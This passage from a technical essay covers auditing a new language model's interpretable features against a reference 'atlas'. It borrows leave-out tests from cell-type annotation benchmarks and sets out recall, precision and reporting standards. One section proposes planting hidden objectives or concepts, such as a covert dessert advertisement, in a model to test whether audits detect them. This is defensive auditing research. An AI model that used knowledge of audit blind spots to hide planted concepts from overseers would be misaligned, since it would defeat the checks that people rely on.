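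The auditor could also turn the description back into a vector and compare it with the original. Lin and Chanin tried this with existing SAE labels and almost always got very bad scores. A low score therefore could not justify a refusal. They suspect that the comparison needs an adjustment because the reconstructor produces full activations, not single directions. Subtracting the reconstruction of a neutral description might help, as in the steering experiments, but this is untested.

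Reconstruction is also a weak test of individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones only on average. Broad themes were more often right than specific details. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make errors easier to inspect by reconstructing the source text from an activation, then having a separate model answer questions about the reconstructed text. Their method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

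Even a perfect reconstruction test would miss errors in the map. If the map turns the knitting direction into the chess direction, the wrong description, "chess notation", will reconstruct the mapped vector very well. The description therefore has to be tested on the new model by using it to predict the feature's activity on unseen text. A verbalizer can suggest a description to test, but it cannot replace the test.

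### Updating the atlas

A feature should get its own entry if it appears in several runs, has a tested explanation and is not just a sum or fragment of existing entries. A behavioural effect strengthens the case but shouldn't be required. The entry should state which models support it, because this can also limit whether the atlas can compute the entry. In an atlas like Wu and Che's, the reference models produce the codes, and they may have no signal for the new entry. The atlas would then need an encoder for the new model.

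If many related features are missing, adding a whole reference model may be better than adding entries one at a time. Lin and colleagues trained separate classifiers on several blood datasets and combined their predictions, which gave higher accuracy and left fewer cells unassigned than using a single dataset.

An entry should be split when it covers groups that differ consistently and the difference matters to the atlas's users. Lin and colleagues used a more detailed reference to divide the "stromal" cells of a mouse lung atlas into smooth muscle cells and matrix fibroblasts, and marker genes supported the division. An interpretability atlas could similarly split "textile crafts" into "knitting" and "sewing". Keeping the broad entry as a parent would let readers compare new results with old ones.

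Either change can affect entries that nobody edited. In the earlier least-squares example, the direction for "desserts" took on 0.64 of the brand's direction. Once the brand has its own entry, that share falls to zero, so the direction for "desserts" in the new model changes even though its label stays the same. If developers retrain the dictionary, "desserts" may also stop activating on mentions of the brand, because the new entry activates on them instead.

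Thresholds also need checking when the atlas grows. A larger atlas can only raise a feature's best similarity or leave it unchanged, so some features that fell below the cut-off will now pass it. Doubling an atlas of random directions raises the chance level by only a few percent, but a single new entry can greatly raise the best similarity of features close to it. The auditor should recompute the calibration scores and retest the labels near each change.

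Updating a verbalizer carries a similar risk. When *Universal Activation Verbalizer* added fact retrieval by training only on the new task, the score on the original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on old and new tasks together kept it at 0.314.

Auditors should therefore report the atlas version, along with the map, comparison texts and thresholds. Suppose the knitting feature is unmatched under version 1 but labelled "knitting patterns" under version 2. Without the version numbers, a reader might conclude that the model had changed. A feature that already has a label may also represent a concept added to the atlas later. For example, a feature labelled "desserts" under version 1 might match "Lunaria Mousse" under version 2. If auditors store each feature's activity on the comparison texts, they can repeat the matching after an update without running the model again.

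## Testing the procedure on gaps that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a new model has and the atlas lacks, so an auditor cannot check a search against the right answers. The auditor can, however, create gaps on purpose and count how many the procedure finds. Biologists call this a leave-out test and run it as follows:

1. They remove every cell of one known type from the reference.
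2. They map a query that contains this type.
3. They count how many cells of the missing type the program leaves unassigned. Ideally, it leaves all of them.
4. They count how many cells of the other types it leaves unassigned. Ideally, it leaves none.

### One missing cell type, ten programs

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *scSuperAnnotator*, ran this test on ten labelling programs. They removed alpha cells, which produce the hormone glucagon, from a human pancreas reference and mapped four other pancreas datasets onto it. One of these datasets contained 886 alpha cells. Five of the programs left a substantial number of them unlabelled.

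| Program | Alpha cells refused | Share of all 886 | Other cells refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHETAH | 885 | 99.9% | 729 |
| scClassify | 863 | 97% | 109 |
| scmapcluster | 762 | 86% | 157 |
| scmapcell | 570 | 64% | 128 |
| scPred | 218 | 25% | 21 |

The other five programs rarely left cells unlabeled and assigned most alpha cells to another type. CHETAH did worse on the other three datasets, where it left far fewer alpha cells unlabeled. scPred missed three quarters of the alpha cells here, yet it ranked first across the four datasets on overall measures such as accuracy. A program can therefore score well overall and still be poor at detecting cell types that the reference lacks.

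Results for a single missing type are also hard to generalise. *SpikGPT* (2025) removed alpha cells too, and its program left 97 percent of them unlabelled with a probability cut-off of 0.95. It labelled most of the rest as a closely related hormone-producing cell. But alpha cells are abundant, and the program might have detected fewer cells of a rarer type. The test of *scATAnno*, a program for data on which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell, was better designed. Its developers removed five types of blood cell one at a time, then ran the program once more with the full reference, which shows what it does when no type is missing.

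Earlier benchmarks gave mixed results. In *Evaluation of single-cell classifiers for single-cell RNA sequencing data sets*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2019) left one of four laboratory cell lines out of the reference. The missing line made up 23 percent of the query, yet the three programs that could leave cells unlabelled mostly gave its cells wrong labels. On blood data with no missing type, the same programs left many cells unlabelled that they should have labelled. In *Evaluation of Cell Type Annotation R Packages on Single-cell RNA-seq Data*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020) removed one or two of five simulated types. None of the five programs that could leave cells unlabelled was among the most accurate at ordinary labelling. In *Evaluation of some aspects in supervised cell type identification for single-cell RNA-seq*, Ma, Su and Wu (2021) removed one or two types from four datasets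 and had more success with a simple probability cut-off.

### Obvious gaps can be harder to detect

A negative control should be the easiest test, because nothing in the query belongs to any type in the reference. Abdelaal, Michielsen and colleagues ran four such controls in *A comparison of automatic cell identification methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data*, training classifiers on one tissue and testing them on another. Two programs left nearly every cell unlabeled in all four. A support vector machine with a rejection option was one of the best classifiers in the rest of the study and did well on three of the controls. When trained on mouse pancreas and tested on mouse brain, however, it produced the false beta cells described earlier.

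Abdelaal and colleagues then removed white blood cells from a blood reference in three tests intended to be increasingly difficult: all T cells, only the CD4 T cells, and only one subtype of CD4 T cells. For almost all the classifiers, the absence of all T cells was harder to detect than the absence of the single subtype, even though T cells differ clearly from everything else in blood.

The support vector machine shows why. When the reference had no T cells, it labelled almost all T cells as B cells. When only the CD4 T cells were missing, the reference still had two kinds of CD8 T cell, and the classifier left 76 percent of the CD4 cells unlabelled. After the researchers also removed one of the CD8 types, it left only 11 percent unlabelled. Two equally good wrong labels each get a probability of about 0.5, which is below the cut-off of 0.7, while a single wrong label gets a probability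 near 1. The cut-off was detecting ties between labels, so closing one gap or opening another nearby could change the result greatly.

The same could happen in an atlas. If "crochet patterns" and "sewing instructions" are equally close to a knitting feature, both labels may fall below a probability cut-off. If the atlas has only one of them, the feature will probably receive that label. A leave-out test should therefore remove a concept's neighbours in some runs and keep them in others.

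When a program groups unfamiliar cells into new clusters, a withheld type that resembles a remaining one may not get its own cluster. In *HiCat*, Bi, Bai and Zhang (2025) kept the ten most abundant of 44 lung cell types in the reference and withheld the other 34. Their program put 252 of 255 mast cells, which resemble none of the ten, into a cluster of their own. But it labelled 736 of 737 AT1 cells as AT2 cells, the other main cell type in the lining of the air sacs. Types with fewer than 20 cells often ended up in mixed clusters or were absorbed by larger ones.

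Bi and colleagues list results for 33 of the withheld types. According to the sum of their counts, at least 62 percent of the withheld cells received the label of a known type. The reference cells came from the same dataset as the query, so there was no batch effect to make the task harder. In an easier test, which withheld one to three types at random from 33 pairs of datasets, this program had done better than six others.

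*CaliMem* (2026), which reuses the T-cell data to evaluate an AI agent for data work, adds two useful precautions. The missing types appear only in the final test, so nobody can tune the classifier on them. A classifier also fails a check if it labels fewer than half of the known cells, because it could otherwise look precise by refusing to label almost every cell.

### Creating gaps in an atlas

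Researchers could test an atlas in several ways. They differ in which parts of the procedure they put under strain.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one entry's label | Whether the rule refuses the next-best label | Whether other entries would absorb the concept |
| Retrain the atlas without the concept | Detection when other entries can absorb it | Detection when the reference models lack the concept too |
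| Plant a behaviour in the new model | Detection of something no reference model has | Detection of concepts from ordinary training |
| Build synthetic activations | Error rates for thousands of features known exactly | Errors that arise when real models break the assumptions |
| Shuffle the new model's inputs | How often chance alone produces a label | Whether the rule refuses labels for related concepts |

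Hiding the label "knitting patterns" is easy, but its atlas entry still helps to reconstruct the new model's activations, so a search of the residual would find no trace of knitting.

Deleting the knitting entry and refitting the map is more realistic, but the other entries keep the form they took while the knitting entry existed. Suppose the entry for "textile crafts" does not activate on knitting patterns because the knitting entry already covered them. Once the knitting entry is deleted, no entry covers knitting, and the knitting feature looks newer than it would if the atlas had never had a knitting entry. Retraining the atlas on texts without knitting avoids this problem, because the "textile crafts" entry then forms without a knitting entry present.

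*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that a missing feature can stay in the residual if it varies widely while the dictionary's features are inactive. But suppose "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, and the dictionary has a feature only for "dog". The best dictionary then has to mix some of the labrador direction into the dog direction, even if the two are perpendicular, much as the fitted map mixed the Lunaria Mousse brand into "desserts" in the earlier example. Hiding a label would never reveal this mixing.

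Retraining with a new random seed also changes many unrelated entries. A crossover design could separate this effect from the effect of the gap. Researchers would choose, say, 80 concepts, train one atlas without the first 40 and another without the other 40, and attach the same new model to both. Each concept would be missing from one atlas and present in the other, and the test would need two training runs instead of 80. Researchers would also have to check that no entry in the retrained atlas still predicts the removed concept, because text filters miss some of the relevant text. This design is a proposal, and it creates gaps only in the dictionary, since the reference models would still represent the removed concepts.

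To test whether the procedure detects a concept that the reference models lack, researchers have to plant that concept in only the new model, as Wu and Che did with their hidden objectives. The test is fair only if the person searching does not know what the others planted. Some of the models should have nothing planted in them, so that the test also shows whether the searcher reports planted concepts that aren't there.

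### Synthetic features and shuffled inputs

Researchers can use synthetic data to test thousands of gaps at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates 768-dimensional activations from 16,384 known features, with about 34 active at a time. The features range from very common to rare. Most belong to hierarchies in which a narrow feature, such as "golden retriever", can be active only when its parent, "dog", is. Training a dictionary on these data takes 15 to 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU.

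The benchmark was built to compare SAE designs, but researchers could adapt it to atlases. They could give a synthetic new model 500 features that the reference data lack, some with a parent in the atlas and some without, and run the entire procedure. The artificial crosscoder test described earlier was similar but had no hierarchies.

Features in the test data need to occur at realistic frequencies. In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, one SAE design recovered almost every feature when all were equally common, but no design recovered even half when some were rare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training a dictionary of 4,096 entries, fewer than the number of true features, because real dictionaries also have fewer entries than the model has features. At least three quarters of the true features will then lack their own entry before anyone withholds one, so the test should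 score these gaps separately from the deliberate ones.

Even the scoring can force matches. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark to check other measures of SAE quality. It pairs learned features with true ones by direction, and separately compares each learned feature's activity with that of the true feature it correlates with best. Both methods give every learned feature a partner, even if the match is poor. In the benchmark, a true feature's most similar neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 on average, so a pair with that similarity is not evidence that the SAE has recovered the true feature.

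Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test, because it is built to satisfy the assumption that features are directions that add up. A method that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a language model, but a method may still fail on a language model after succeeding on the benchmark.

Researchers can build a control in which no feature has a real match by pairing the new model's activations for each document with the atlas codes for a different document. This is like mapping brain cells onto a pancreas atlas, and every label the procedure assigns is false. They have to shuffle the pairs before fitting the map and score the labels on text not used for fitting. A flexible map can fit even mismatched training data closely, and shuffling after the fit would miss this error. Like the chance test for single labels, this control does not detect false labels that come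 from real resemblance.

### What to measure

Researchers should measure both recall (the share of absent concepts flagged) and the false novelty rate (the share of present concepts flagged by mistake) over the whole procedure. Suppose they withhold 40 concepts from the atlas, the new model's dictionary has features for 30 of them, the refusal rule flags 24 of those, and 20 pass the later checks. The refusal rule flagged 24 out of 30, or 80 percent, but the recall of the whole procedure is 20 out of 40, or 50 percent.

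Precision, the share of flags that are correct, falls when absent concepts are rare, as in the earlier example with 10,000 features. If $r$ is the recall, $f$ the false novelty rate and $\pi$ the share of features that are absent from the atlas, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Abdelaal and colleagues list 2,133 cells for the pancreas dataset with 886 alpha cells. If Qi and colleagues used all of them, alpha cells, the missing type, made up 42 percent of the query. The last column below applies each program's two error rates to a case where only 3 percent of items are missing from the reference, as in the 10,000-feature example.

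| Program | False novelty rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 3 percent absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHETAH | 58% | 55% | 5% |
| scClassify | 9% | 89% | 26% |
| scmapcluster | 13% | 83% | 17% |
| scmapcell | 10% | 82% | 16% |
| scPred | 2% | 91% | 31% |

A program whose flags were 89 percent correct in the test would be wrong on three of every four flags under conditions closer to an audit. Researchers should therefore report precision at the share of absent features they expect, and show how it changes if the actual share differs.

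Average recall can also hide the cases an auditor cares about most. The invented results below are for 80 withheld concepts. A concept counts as close if its similarity to the nearest remaining entry exceeds a threshold fixed before the test.

| | Far from every entry | Close to an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the texts | 19 of 20 found | 11 of 20 found |
| Rare in the texts | 12 of 20 found | 2 of 20 found |

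Overall recall is 55 percent, but it is only 10 percent for rare concepts that resemble an existing entry. A hidden advertisement for a dessert would be one such concept. Researchers should also list the labels that the missed concepts received, because a wrong label that sounds harmless does more damage than an obviously absurd one.

### How little a small test proves

If a procedure has a true recall of $r$, it finds all of $n$ independent gaps with probability $r^n$. The usual 95 percent interval rules out any $r$ for which this probability is below 2.5 percent, so after $n$ successes in $n$ trials its lower end is

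$$r_{\text{low}}=0.025^{1/n}$$

| Successes | Lowest recall compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 54% |
| 30 of 30 | 88% |
| 72 of 72 | 95% |
| 368 of 368 | 99% |

A procedure that misses nearly half of such gaps could thus still find all six. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Wu and Che describe their six successful runs as three random seeds for each of two models. Runs that differ only in their seed share a model and much of their data, so if one succeeds, the others probably will too. If runs on the same model always had the same outcome, there would be only two independent trials, and the lower limit would drop to 16 percent.

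When seeds agree only partly, a standard correction gives the approximate number of independent trials. For $n$ runs in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes in the same group, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Testing 30 concepts with five seeds each gives 150 runs. If $\rho$ is 0.8, these are equivalent to about 36 independent trials, barely more than the 30 that one seed per concept would give. Extra computing time is therefore better used to test more concepts than to run more seeds. The interval applies only to concepts like the ones tested, so testing a hundred fictional brands would reveal little about the recall of subtle political framing.

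Measuring the false novelty rate also requires a large sample. If a procedure flags none of 300 features known to be in the atlas, its false novelty rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. In a dictionary with 9,700 features that have a match, that rate would produce about 120 false flags.

### A minimum report

How well an empty search result supports the claim that an atlas is complete depends on how likely the search was to find a missing concept. If the new model has $N$ concepts that the atlas lacks, and the search finds each one independently with probability $r$, it finds none of them with probability $(1-r)^N$. At a recall $r$ of 55 percent, the search would have at least a 5 percent chance of finding nothing with up to three concepts missing. At the 10 percent recall for rare concepts close to an atlas entry, it would have at least that chance with up to 28 missing.

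To let a reader judge such a claim, the auditor should publish at least the following:

1. The versions of the atlas and the new model, the comparison texts, the map and the thresholds, with a statement of which choices the auditor fixed before the test.
2. The method used to create the gaps, the number of distinct concepts and of seeds, and whether the person searching knew the answers.
3. The recall of the whole procedure with its interval, both overall and by frequency and closeness, and the labels that missed concepts received.
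4. The false novelty rate with its interval, from a control with no deliberate gap, and the number of labels assigned to shuffled inputs.
5. The expected precision at a stated share of absent features.
6. The number of the new model's features that the auditor searched, flagged, confirmed and left undecided, and the largest number of missing concepts that would still be compatible with the result.
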